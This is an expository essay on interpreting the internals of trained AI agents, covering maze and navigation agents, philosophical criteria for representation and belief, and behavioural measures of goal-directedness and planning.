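# Interpreting the internal dynamics of trained AI agents: behaviour or cognition

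## Trained agents, their internal states and the two kinds of claim

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions, which affect what it observes next. A chess program, a simulated animal looking for food and a language model that browses the web are all agents. In most current agents, a neural network chooses the actions. The network is a large set of adjustable numbers whose values come from a training procedure, not a programmer. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers only have to design the training, and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

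Interpretability research tries to work out the mechanisms a network has learned in training. A researcher with a copy of the network can record every number it computes, alter any of them and rerun the same situation, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Researchers disagree about what can be concluded from the recordings. Some find a map or a plan in the activity of a maze-walking network, while others think similar activity only encodes what the network is about to do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) likens the field's shift to studying networks' internals to psychology's move from behaviourism, which studied only observable behaviour, to cognitive neuroscience. But looking inside a network does not guarantee findings about cognition, because a recording may only show where the network will go next.

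### The agent loop

One example is a maze of square cells with one exit. At each time step t, the network receives an observation o(t), such as four numbers that indicate whether the neighbouring cells are open or walled off, and outputs an action a(t), which is up, down, left or right. The simulator moves the agent if the chosen cell is open and otherwise leaves it in place. It then returns the next observation and a reward, a number that scores the step (1 for reaching the exit, 0 for anything else). This repeats until the agent reaches the exit or time runs out. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It usually gives a probability for each action instead of a single choice.

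The network's weights are the strengths of the connections between its units. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the agent walks. Its activations are the units' outputs for a particular input, and they change at every step. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a real network of this kind, which steers an agent through mazes towards cheese. The network has about 3.5 million weights in 15 convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filter at every place in an image). At one point about halfway through, it produces 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids of 16 by 16 whose cells correspond to regions of the maze.

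The cheese-seeking network gets by without memory, since its input shows the whole maze. The agent in the toy example could not. From the inside, two corridors can look identical, and the right turn depends on how the agent got there. A recurrent network deals with this by carrying a list of activations, the hidden state h, from one step to the next:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t))

The weights determine the function f. The network computes the probabilities of the four actions from h(t+1) and samples a(t) from them. In this arrangement, anything in the agent's past that affects its next move has to pass through h, which is why so much of the research focuses on h.

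Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained a recurrent agent to cross simulated copies of real houses. The agent had no vision and received only its position and heading relative to the start, plus the coordinates of the goal. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. In houses it had never entered, it reached the goal 95.1% of the time. When the researchers limited its memory to only the latest observation, it almost never succeeded, and its performance kept improving until the memory covered about a thousand steps. The agent therefore relies heavily on its hidden state, but how it uses that state is harder to determine.

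### What "model-free" means

The blind agent was trained by reinforcement learning for around two billion steps. At each step it received a reward equal to the reduction in walking distance to the goal, minus 0.001 to discourage unnecessary steps. It also received 2.5 for stopping in the right place. The training algorithm compared the rewards that followed an action with the network's own estimate of future reward, then adjusted the weights to make actions that did better than expected more probable.

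Training of this sort is model-free, meaning that the engineers supplied no component that predicts what will happen after a move and no search procedure that tries out moves in advance. A conventional chess program has both. It applies the rules to generate possible continuations, scores the resulting positions and picks a move based on the scores.

"Model-free" describes only what the engineers built into the agent. A recurrent network with enough capacity might still learn to predict consequences and compare options within its own activations, if doing so earned more reward. Whether any network does this has to be tested empirically, and one well-studied candidate is a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

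### How a transformer differs

Most language-model agents use a different architecture, the transformer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the program that assembles the prompt, carries out the model's chosen actions and feeds back the results.

A standard transformer takes in the whole text so far, its context, as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it computes a list of activations, which each successive layer revises. The internal dynamics therefore run from layer to layer. The model has no hidden state that it updates once per time step, so it gets information about the past from the text. In practice the software stores the activations of earlier tokens to save time, but the model could recompute them from the same text.

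*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the language model GPT-OSS-20B on mazes printed as text grids, with exactly one token per cell. The model is given the entire grid, writes out some reasoning and then names a direction. Each token has 2,880 activations at each layer, and the researchers recorded them at a few positions before and after the reasoning. Part of the agent's plan may already be written in plain words in its context, so a claim about its activations has to concern something more than that written text.

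### One finding, two readings

"The future route can be read from the hidden state" sounds like a single result. It supports two quite different claims.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies recurrent agents trained by a model-free method to survive in a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 cells. An agent sees only a window of 9 by 11 cells. It has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators, and because its food sources run out, it must leave them and come back later. The researchers recorded the agent's hidden state, 512 numbers, at every step. They then fitted a linear formula that uses the hidden state at one time to estimate the agent's position at another. The estimates beat chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future.

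On the behavioural reading, the result shows only that the hidden state predicts what the agent will do. An observer who has the 512 numbers can say roughly where the agent will be in 50 steps. On the cognitive reading, the agent holds a route, or at least a destination, and this is why it walks as it does. Simmons-Edler and colleagues favour something close to the cognitive reading. They mostly write of "planning-like" behaviour, but they also take the result to reveal a capacity for planning.

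Changing the network's hidden state could distinguish the readings. Suppose a researcher could alter only the part of h from which the formula extracts the future position, so that it indicates a lake in the north instead of a herd in the south. The agent should then turn north if it was acting on a stored destination, but it may continue south if the hidden state merely correlated with the route.

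A model's activations can easily correlate with its future outputs even when it has no plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs the even numbers in order, starting from 0. A decoder could probably predict many of its future outputs from its activations, yet the task requires no planning. They conclude that a claim of planning needs causal evidence. A similar example in a maze is an agent that always keeps the wall on its left. Its current position and heading, together with the layout, determine its next fifty steps, but it need not represent any of them.

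The foraging agents habitually begin with widening loops around their starting point and later return to it occasionally. Because of these habits, a formula that recovered only the agent's present position from the hidden state could still predict its future position fairly well. The chance baseline does not rule this out, because it is based on how far the agent moves in an average step. A stricter test would be whether the hidden state predicts the route better than present position and recent movement do.

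The suspicion is stronger because, besides the reward, the agents had an auxiliary objective of outputting their current position, with a penalty for the squared error. When the researchers removed this objective, decoding fell to chance. The position signal was therefore partly a product of this objective, which is in some tension with the paper's statement that the planning-like behaviour arose "purely through emergent dynamics". However, the objective concerned the agent's current position, not its future one. Agents trained without it also did worse in large arenas, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues attribute to the missing position information. This is some evidence that the agents use a sense of place, but not that they use a route, and the agents being compared differ in their whole course of training, not only in this signal.

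*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) applies a version of the more demanding comparison to fruit flies walking on a ball and to recurrent agents in a simulation of the same set-up. The analysis predicts the direction of a future turn from internal activity recorded several seconds earlier, and compares its accuracy with that of a prediction from behaviour alone. If internal activity gave the better prediction, that would show that it does more than duplicate visible movement. It would not establish the cognitive reading, because a slow internal rhythm that biases the agent towards turning left or right could predict turns very well without representing any destination.

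Broadly, a behavioural claim is about what the agent does or will do, with internal activity used as a record or predictor of that behaviour. A cognitive claim is that an internal state stands for something and guides action because of what it stands for. Showing that a state stands for something requires further criteria, including that the state can be wrong. Neither claim implies that the agent is conscious. An agent could hold a map, consult it and be misled by it without having any subjective experience. Van Duijn and colleagues treat consciousness as a separate and more speculative topic, for which there is no agreed measure inside a network.

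A paper's vocabulary is a poor guide to which claim it makes. Wijmans and colleagues use "map" for a spatial representation that makes things like shortcuts possible. They say this falls short of a "cognitive map" in one established sense, which requires an animal to be able to reach a goal from any starting place without being told where it is. Arghal and colleagues use the stronger term, "cognitive map", for the grid that their decoder reconstructs from the language model's activations, and they call its contents the agent's beliefs, although they have weaker evidence that the agent uses this information.

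### Kinds of evidence

Van Duijn and colleagues sort the evidence for cognitive claims into three levels: what a system does, what information its activations encode, and whether that information plays a causal role. A finer division helps because the methods fail in different ways.

- Behaviour shows what there is to explain, and how much of it a simple rule explains without any look inside.
- Decoding shows that information about, say, the goal is present in the activations.
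- Dynamics show how a hidden state changes over time, including whether it settles, cycles or holds on to something that the agent saw long ago.
- Intervention shows whether changing an internal state changes the action, and so whether the network uses it.
- Weights show the procedure by which the network computes the state and turns it into a choice.
- Controls show how often the same analysis reports a plan or a map where there is none, for instance in an untrained network.

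The maze-solving agents show how much decoding and intervention can differ. Mini and colleagues studied an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they placed the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Without looking inside the network, they could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three measures of distance in the maze, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". They then found, by eye, eleven of the network's 128 grids whose activity tracked the position of the cheese, and replaced the activations in those grids with ones from a different maze. The agent's most probable action at the decisive junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting a single activation to a high value was often enough to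 draw the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze, though not towards every part. These results are fairly good evidence that the network uses a representation of where the cheese is, but they are little help in determining whether it represents the way there.

Arghal and colleagues could also decode the approximate position of the goal and, to some extent, the next few moves. But when they altered the activations of a single layer at the kind of position where their decoders worked, the agent's choices did not change. Replacing activations had an effect only when it was done in all layers at once, at either the grid tokens or the token just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so the experiment is weak evidence about any internal map between the grid and the answer. The researchers call the experiments preliminary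 and leave open whether the decoded information affects the agent's choices.

The blind agent falls somewhere in the middle. Wijmans and colleagues took its hidden state at the end of a journey and implanted it in a second agent, which then had to make the same journey. On a measure that combines success with directness of the path, the original agent scored 62.9% and the recipient 85.0%, because the recipient cut out detours. As a control, they led an untrained network along the same path and implanted its hidden state instead. This helped no more than a blank memory, and the recipient scored 13 points higher with the trained agent's memory than with either. So training had led the first agent to store something useful about the house. But the recipient had also been trained with implanted memories and had learned to use them. The first agent plausibly steered by the same information, but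 the transplant does not test this.

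## What would make an internal state cognitive

Machine-learning papers often call any list of activations inside a network a representation. In that sense, every trained agent represents its surroundings, because its activations depend on its input. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly, for a state that stands for something and thereby helps to explain what the system gets right and wrong. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned conditions that these philosophers widely accept into tests that a researcher can run on a network. Her examples are language models, but the tests require only a task, some activations partway through the network, and outputs that can be better or worse.

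### Three criteria and one hidden unit

Suppose a maze agent has a hidden unit that fires when there is a wall directly ahead. For the unit to represent walls, Harding's criteria require the following:

- Information: the unit's activity carries information about walls.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the unit can, at least in principle, be wrong about a wall.

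To test for information, the researcher trains a probe, a simple model that predicts "wall" or "no wall" from the activations, and scores it on situations left out of its training. The underlying quantity is mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Z is whether the agent faces a wall, and h is the unit's activity. H(Z) measures, in bits, an observer's uncertainty about the wall before seeing h, and H(Z | h) measures it afterwards. Suppose the agent faces a wall on 250 of 1,000 steps, and the unit fires on 240 of those and on 15 of the other 750. The observer's uncertainty then falls from 0.81 bits to 0.16, so the mutual information is about 0.65 bits. This is a strong correlation, but mutual information is symmetrical, so the walls carry just as much information about the unit as the unit does about the walls. A unit with the opposite firing pattern, silent whenever this one fires,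 would also get the same score.

Researchers can silence the unit to test whether the rest of the network uses it. If the agent then walks into walls, the network was probably relying on the unit. Harding adds two safeguards. First, performance has to get worse in the expected way. If the agent starts spinning in open corridors instead, that is poor evidence that the network was using the unit for information about walls. Second, silencing the unit should leave other information in the activations roughly unchanged, which researchers can check with further probes. If the unit's activity also varied with speed, for instance, the agent might be hitting walls because it misjudges its speed.

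Harding's test of use makes the activations less informative, so that a probe's output becomes uncertain. Silencing this unit is slightly different, because the unit is normally silent when the path is open. Switching it off therefore makes a probe indicate with high confidence that there is no wall. Holding the unit at an intermediate level would be closer to Harding's test, and the agent might then also hesitate in open corridors. Both experiments can provide evidence about use, but we should expect different mistakes from each. Predicting those mistakes in advance gives a researcher better evidence than only observing a drop in performance.

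Suppose someone paints a dark line across the floor of an open corridor. The unit fires and the agent turns away, though nothing blocks its path. To test whether the unit misrepresented the line as a wall, the researcher corrects the activation by switching the unit off at the line, leaving everything else unchanged. The agent should then walk straight on. If it still turns, the unit is not the source of the error, or not the only one. Harding gives the example of a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. If the model makes this error because it takes "waltzes" for a verb, shifting the activations towards "noun" should make it more likely to accept the sentence.

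A bare correlation, however weak, cannot be wrong about a particular case. But the unit's response to the painted line is an error only if the unit stands for walls. If it stands for dark lines, the response was correct. If every wall in the training mazes had a dark line along its base, no probe could distinguish these two interpretations on those mazes.

Harding deals with this by fixing the task in advance and judging errors against it. She offers the criteria as building blocks, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions, because theories of representation fill them in differently. Some would deny that the painted line is a case of misrepresentation, because the unit works as it always did and only the environment has changed. Interpretability researchers have nonetheless begun to adopt the criteria. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in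 Mechanistic Interpretability*, use them to say when activations count as representations.

### Content from function

The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives a more principled reason to choose walls over dark lines. On his account, representations are internal entities that stand in exploitable relations to the world and interact in internal processes that serve a task or function. An exploitable relation may be a correlation, like that between smoke and fire, or a correspondence, like that between a map and a street plan. The function comes from the system's history, in which natural selection or learning stabilised a behaviour because of what it achieved.

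Training made the maze agent more likely to turn where going straight would have wasted time against a wall. The unit's correlation with walls explains why turning helped. Its correlation with dark lines explains this only insofar as the lines accompanied walls. So the unit represents walls, and its response to a painted line with no wall is an error.

This history is unusually well documented for a trained agent, because the engineers wrote down the reward, but it does not always single out one content. Mini and colleagues' agent would have earned similar rewards in training by heading for the cheese or for the top right corner, so an activation that tracked both would have no obvious content on Shea's account. Language models are harder still because, as Harding points out, they go through several stages of training with different objectives and also perform tasks for which nobody trained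 them.

### More than a name for a cause

Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, poses the "job description challenge", which is to explain how a physical state functions as a representation in the system that contains it. A theory of content does not explain this. Cognitive scientists often call a state a representation because it responds reliably to some stimulus and then influences other states. Ramsey thinks such states are only relay circuits or causal mediators.

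The wall unit looks very much like a relay. A toy car with a switch in its bumper also has an internal state that responds to walls and makes it turn, and we can explain the car fully without mentioning what the switch stands for. In his opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey asks the reader to try to imagine an account of the mind without representations. Such an account would presumably still contain internal states that respond to input and produce behaviour, and many researchers would call those states representations. The claim that minds use representations is meant to be empirical, but it could then hardly turn out false.

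Ramsey thinks models do meet the challenge. If a system solves a problem by operating on an internal model, parts of the model have to stand in for parts of what it models. A maze agent with a stored layout might work out that the left corridor is a dead end without entering it. The layout helps only because its parts are related to each other in the same way as the corridors, so an explanation that left out what the parts stand for would not show why the agent succeeds.

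Ramsey found such models in theories that treat the mind as a symbol-processing program, and mostly not in theories based on neural networks. But he was assessing what the theories proposed, and a network may have learned a model that its designers never described. Whether it has is an empirical question. The blind agent's memory, which let a second agent cut out the first one's detours, is a better candidate for such a model than the wall unit.

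Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that current machine learning uses "representation" for practically any causal step between input and output, so the word no longer picks out a useful kind of thing. He proposes four conditions that are jointly sufficient for representation, but leaves open whether they are necessary. An internal state R represents a feature z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A system exploits the information when its behaviour varies with R in a way that fits R's content. For example, someone who navigates with a map of Toronto exploits the information in it, but someone who uses the map to soak up spilled milk does not.

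Yetman thinks representations are useful for explaining robust behaviour, which is behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. He borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many conditions. If the squirrel represents its goal and its surroundings, one explanation covers all these cases, while an account of the underlying physical events would differ from case to case.

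Yetman does not require success. Someone who consistently holds a map the wrong way round will consistently get lost, but still has a map. He also does not list misrepresentation as a separate condition. His conditions exclude a lot of idle correlation, but they probably do not exclude relays. The bumper switch works in any maze and from any angle, so it also enables robust behaviour.

Part of this dispute is about which question the word "representation" should help answer. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) surveys the word's meanings in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science and arranges them in three levels. At the first level, a representation is any state that carries information, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that the rest of the system could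 process. The retina's output, for example, carries information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process it further before a simple decoder could extract that information. At the third level, the system uses the state.

The survey presents the levels as suited to different research projects, with none more correct than the others. It also gives an example of what the information level misses. A person wearing glasses that flip the image left to right will reach left for an object on the right. Their visual system carries as much information as before, so the amount of information cannot explain the mistake.

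The tolerance is reasonable as long as the conclusion claims no more than the evidence supports. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise holds that a claim about language models should specify whether it concerns the formation of a representation or its use.

### Beliefs and goals

Even a state that meets Harding's criteria may be a long way from a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what a language model's internal marking of sentences as true or false would need in order to count as belief-like. They set four requirements, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

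- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: they are consistent with one another, across logical combinations and rephrasings.
- Uniformity: the same decoding method works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in a way appropriate to belief, when it produces its output.

None of these tests is enough alone. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to detect true sentences, and the probes did so with high accuracy. But when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that coincides with truth only in the original kind of sentence. Coherence is not enough because other properties of sentences, such as being what most Westerners believe,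 are about as consistent as truth. The little evidence on uniformity looks unfavourable. Marks and Tegmark found that the activations separate true from false differently for affirmative and negative statements about cities.

It is difficult to test whether a model uses an internal state as a belief, because honest and deceptive models both do better with true beliefs but produce different outputs. Herrmann and Levinstein see no need for a separate misrepresentation criterion, since a state that marks sentences as true or false can always mark one incorrectly.

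They leave open whether beliefs should also be consistent over time, partly because researchers do not yet have good methods for measuring this in language models. This is a natural requirement for a recurrent agent. If the decoded position is two cells west of the exit and the agent then steps one cell east, the decoded position should be one cell west of the exit. A probe could score reasonably well at each time step even if the decoded map jumped around too much to be useful for navigation.

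A belief involves both a content and an attitude to that content. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that interpretability should recover both. A system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active may represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude also matters, because a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and probabilities. For a chess program, the record might include the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the resulting goal of making that move.

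Chalmers finds two principles behind most theories of mental content. The first concerns what a state carries information about, and the second concerns what the system does with that information. Probes supply evidence about the first, and interventions about the second. This use of internal evidence distinguishes his approach from Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which attributes beliefs based on behaviour. He also notes that probes need known facts to train on, and that it is unclear how to extend them from beliefs to goals.

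Even the wall unit's attitude is uncertain. The agent usually turns when it meets a wall, so the unit's firing might mean "there is a wall ahead" or "turn now". Two unusual mazes would help to distinguish these. In one, the exit is a button on a wall, so the agent should walk straight up to it. In the other, the agent has to turn at an open junction. Firing only in the first maze suggests a description of the surroundings, and firing only in the second suggests a command. Similarly, a hidden state that predicts a forager's arrival at a lake could be a forecast or a goal.

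### The thermostat

Even if a state passes all of Harding's tests, it is not clear that the system is doing anything we would call cognition, because a household thermostat seems to pass them too. A metal strip inside it bends with the temperature, so the strip carries information. The bend switches the heating on and off, so the thermostat uses that information. If someone holds a lighter to the strip in a freezing room, the heating goes off because the strip misrepresents the room's temperature.

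Chalmers accepts this consequence. He says a thermostat plausibly has a representation that the temperature is 60 degrees and a goal that it be 70. He calls such states generalised propositional attitudes and defines them so that they do not require a mind. This definition lets researchers investigate an agent's goals without first agreeing on whether it has a mind. But it also means finding a representation in a network is not by itself a striking discovery.

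Another reply restricts which systems can have representations. *Representation Re-construed* argues that scientists attribute representations to states that respond to stimuli only in systems they construe as organisms, which excludes the thermostat. This may well describe scientific practice correctly, but it helps little with a simulated forager, because whether to treat the forager like an animal is part of the dispute.

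A thermostat has a state that stands for the temperature in a thin sense, but nobody would say that it has a map or a plan. It seems better to accept that thin sense and ask what more a particular cognitive claim requires.

### Further marks of cognition

One proposed mark of a cognitive state is independence from current input. The wall unit fires only while a wall is in view, whereas an agent with a map can act on a wall it passed two hundred steps ago. A researcher can test for this independence by removing the wall from the input and checking whether the state persists and still guides the agent. The mark fits memory and navigation well, but it is contested as a general requirement on representation. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* argues that it conflicts with how sensory ecologists explain animal behaviour, since a state that ties a fixed response to a fixed stimulus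 can still function as a representation. Independence is also not sufficient, because a unit can oscillate slowly regardless of the input without representing anything.

Flexibility of use is a more demanding criterion. Ward (2026) addresses Ramsey's challenge for directive states, which specify something to bring about, and argues that such a state is a representation only if it can be separated from particular behaviours. If one state leads the agent to the exit by walking, pushing a block aside or waiting for a door to open, it makes sense to explain all of these behaviours by reference to the exit. There is no need to mention the exit if the state only ever produces a left turn, because describing it as producing that turn is enough to explain the behaviour.

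A similar mark applies to states that describe the world. A belief leads to action only in combination with a goal, so an agent that represents a wall should be able to use the same state to avoid the wall, follow it or press a button on it. This mark bears directly on Ramsey's worry, because a belief's effect depends on the rest of the system, while a relay's is fixed. The mark is hard to apply to an agent that has only ever had one goal. The simulated foragers are more promising because they need both food and water. If altering one internal estimate of position misdirected the search for each, that would be fairly good evidence of a shared map.

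Comparing alternatives is specifically a mark of planning, since acting on a map is cognitive even if the agent weighs no options. A planning agent must also represent things that are not the case and may never be, such as the result of a move it decides against. Planning therefore requires supposition, which Chalmers lists as an attitude distinct from belief. Suppositions are hard to decode because a rejected route leaves no trace in the agent's behaviour against which to train or check a probe. Baker and colleagues also note that if representing something just means carrying information about an actual state of the world, it is unclear what an imagined scenario would carry information about.

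An intervention can partly get around this. Suppose a researcher finds activity that seems to correspond to the left corridor while the agent is taking the right one, and alters only the part that seems to represent what is at the end of the left corridor. If the agent was comparing the two, making the left corridor look better should cause it to switch, and making it look worse should not change its choice. We would not expect this pattern from a stored habit of turning right. A thermostat would not show it either, but a conventional chess program would, so even a clear result would be evidence of planning without settling whether the system has a mind.

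## What behaviour alone can establish

Some philosophers think that a system has beliefs and goals if it behaves in the right way. If they are right, we can find out whether a maze agent wants the cheese without looking inside it. Daniel Dennett holds the best-known version of this view. His *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance relies on the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance relies on its purpose. For example, almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. The predictor works out which beliefs and desires the system ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act on them.

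The intentional stance, which predicts a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, works well for a chess computer. We can predict, for example, that the computer will leave a knight alone if taking it would later lose it a rook. The stance also works, to a limited extent, for clams and thermostats. Dennett holds that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if the stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. He thinks that whether a system has beliefs is an objective matter, but that only the success of these predictions can confirm it.

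*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) responds to the worry that the beliefs might exist only in the observer's interpretation. It argues that a pattern really exists in some data if there is a description of the data that is shorter than listing them item by item. Its example is a picture of 900 dots that form black and white bars with some noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits if the noise is light, but saves nothing if the noise obscures the bars.

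The same calculation applies to an agent. A record of 1,000 moves in a maze, with four options per move, takes 2,000 bits. Suppose 950 of those moves follow the shortest route to the cheese. Someone who already has the maze layouts then needs only that rule and a list of the 50 exceptions, which takes about 365 bits. By this standard, the agent's pursuit of the cheese is a real pattern. But the rule "it keeps the wall on its left" might compress another agent's moves just as well, and we would hardly call that a goal. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives one reason to want descriptions in terms of goals. They group acts that a chemical explanation would treat as unrelated, such as the different things an animal does because it thinks they will get it food.

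### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure based on Dennett's idea, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better an observer predicts an agent's choices by assuming that the agent pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

Their simplest example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The hypothesis is that the mouse values getting the cheese at +1 and missing it at −1. This does not yet predict anything definite, because a mouse could pursue cheese competently or clumsily. The method therefore considers a whole family of mice, which differ in how reliably they act on the goal but are otherwise as random as possible:

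π_β(move) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the move)

A mouse with β = 0 tosses a coin, and one with a very large β almost always goes to the cheese. The observer uses whichever β predicts the real mouse best:

MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(move) − log(1/number of options)]

Suppose the real mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best β then predicts 80%, and the average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. With a coin-toss prediction, the average is ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. In Dennett's terms, the goal hypothesis saves 0.28 bits per move for the 80% mouse and one bit for the perfect one.

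MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on agents in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell, even for optimal agents, as they enlarged the region that counted as the goal. More policies reach a larger goal region, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. When the method could search for a goal that fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agents always went to the nearest squares of the region and a narrower goal predicted this better.

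The score depends heavily on which variables are chosen. Any agent that always responds to the same situation in the same way is maximally directed towards performing the actions it performs, so scoring a language model on the text it outputs would be uninformative. An agent may also get a low score because the chosen variables leave out the thing it pursues. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the amount of evidence that the chosen variables provide, and a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not evidence that there is none. A mouse that reliably runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, although a change of sign would fix that.

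The score also depends on the situations in which the researcher observes the agent. The network that Mini and colleagues studied was trained in mazes that always had the cheese near one corner. In those mazes, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" predict almost the same moves and should get similar scores. Only mazes with the cheese elsewhere can distinguish the two.

### The lookup table

Even with the right variables and situations, the score depends only on the policy. Two agents that would always make the same choices get the same score, however differently they work. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used cases of this sort to argue that intelligence cannot consist of behaviour alone. He imagined a machine whose replies in conversation might be as good as a person's, although it only looks them up in an enormous stored list of sensible conversations.

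Suppose we recorded the action that a trained maze-solving network would choose in every possible situation. A machine that looked up its actions in this table would behave exactly like the network in every test, so by Dennett's standard it would want the cheese just as much. But it would not compare routes or predict anything, even if the network did both.

The usual reply is that nobody could build such a table. A 10 by 10 grid in which each square is either open or walled off has 2^100 possible layouts, or about 10^30. Even without the many layouts that have no route to the cheese, there would be far too many to store. If a network with only a few million weights, like the cheese-seeking one, does well in mazes drawn at random from this set, it must have learned something more compact than a list of answers.

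This reply does not refute Block. His point was that equal behaviour does not guarantee equal processes, and an imaginary table is enough to show that. But the reply does mean that behaviour can be good evidence about processes once we account for how little a network can store. The strength of this evidence depends on the test. An agent that always walks through the same 100-cell maze to the same exit needs a table with only 100 entries, which a small network could easily learn. Even when a test rules out a table, many other processes remain possible, such as a few simple rules that work in most mazes.

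### Telling a habit from a plan

A habit here is a stored response to a situation, kept because it earned reward in the past. A planning agent chooses by predicting and comparing the consequences of its options. Habit and planning can produce the same behaviour in familiar circumstances, so behavioural tests change something that should affect only one of them.

One option is to change the goal. If a rat has learned to press a lever for food, an experimenter can make the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and then see whether it still presses. If the rat stops at once, before it could learn that pressing no longer brings anything it wants, it was probably pressing to get the food. Researchers can run this test on a trained network only if they can change its goal. They can do this with an agent that takes its destination as an input, or with a simulated forager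 that is sometimes hungry and sometimes thirsty.

Another option is to block a route. Suppose a maze has three routes to the exit, of 10, 14 and 20 steps, and the two shorter ones share their final stretch. An agent that knows the maze then finds a wall across that stretch. If it only ranks the routes by past success, it should try the 14-step route next and run into the same wall. If it infers that the wall blocks both shorter routes, it should go directly to the 20-step route. The details of the maze matter because an agent that always keeps the wall on its left also gets around many obstacles, without knowing where any route leads.

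Researchers can also give the agent more time before it has to move. A search can use that time to look further ahead, whereas a lookup table returns the same answer however long it has. Improvement with extra time is therefore some evidence of a search, and researchers have found such improvement in a network that plays Sokoban. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, since the agent may have finished planning before its first move.

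An agent that passes all three tests might still not be planning, even though it is doing more than repeating old responses. For example, a network could solve mazes by repeatedly marking dead ends as closed until only one path is left. If someone moves the exit or adds a wall, it finds the new path. In a larger maze it needs more rounds of marking, so extra time helps. Yet it never considers a route and evaluates where it leads. Behavioural tests can rule out only the alternatives to planning that the experimenter has thought of.

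### Recovering a world model from choices

A more general argument from behaviour does not require thinking up rival explanations. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its choices contain the information needed to predict the effects of its actions. The proof places no conditions on how the agent works or was trained.

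In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. P is the fixed probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. A world model is an approximation of all these probabilities. The theorem uses three further notions:

- A goal-conditioned agent is a policy that takes in a goal, along with everything that has happened so far, and returns an action.
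- The goal depth n is the number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve in order. "Clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger" has depth 3.
- The failure rate d limits how far the agent may fall short. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − d) times that of the best possible policy.

The proof uses either-or goals that act as bets for the agent. Suppose one cell of a maze is icy, so that an attempt to move up from it succeeds with probability 0.7. A researcher who does not know this number gives the agent this goal: either go left first, then try to move up from the icy cell ten times and succeed at most k times; or go right first, then try ten times and succeed more than k times.

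The agent cannot influence how often it succeeds, so it can only choose the likelier alternative, and its first step reveals its choice. At k = 6, the chance of more than six successes is 0.65, so the best possible agent goes right. At k = 7, the chance of at most seven successes is 0.62, so it goes left. The researcher raises k from zero, sees the agent switch at 7, and divides 7 by the ten attempts to get an estimate of 0.7. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole world model.

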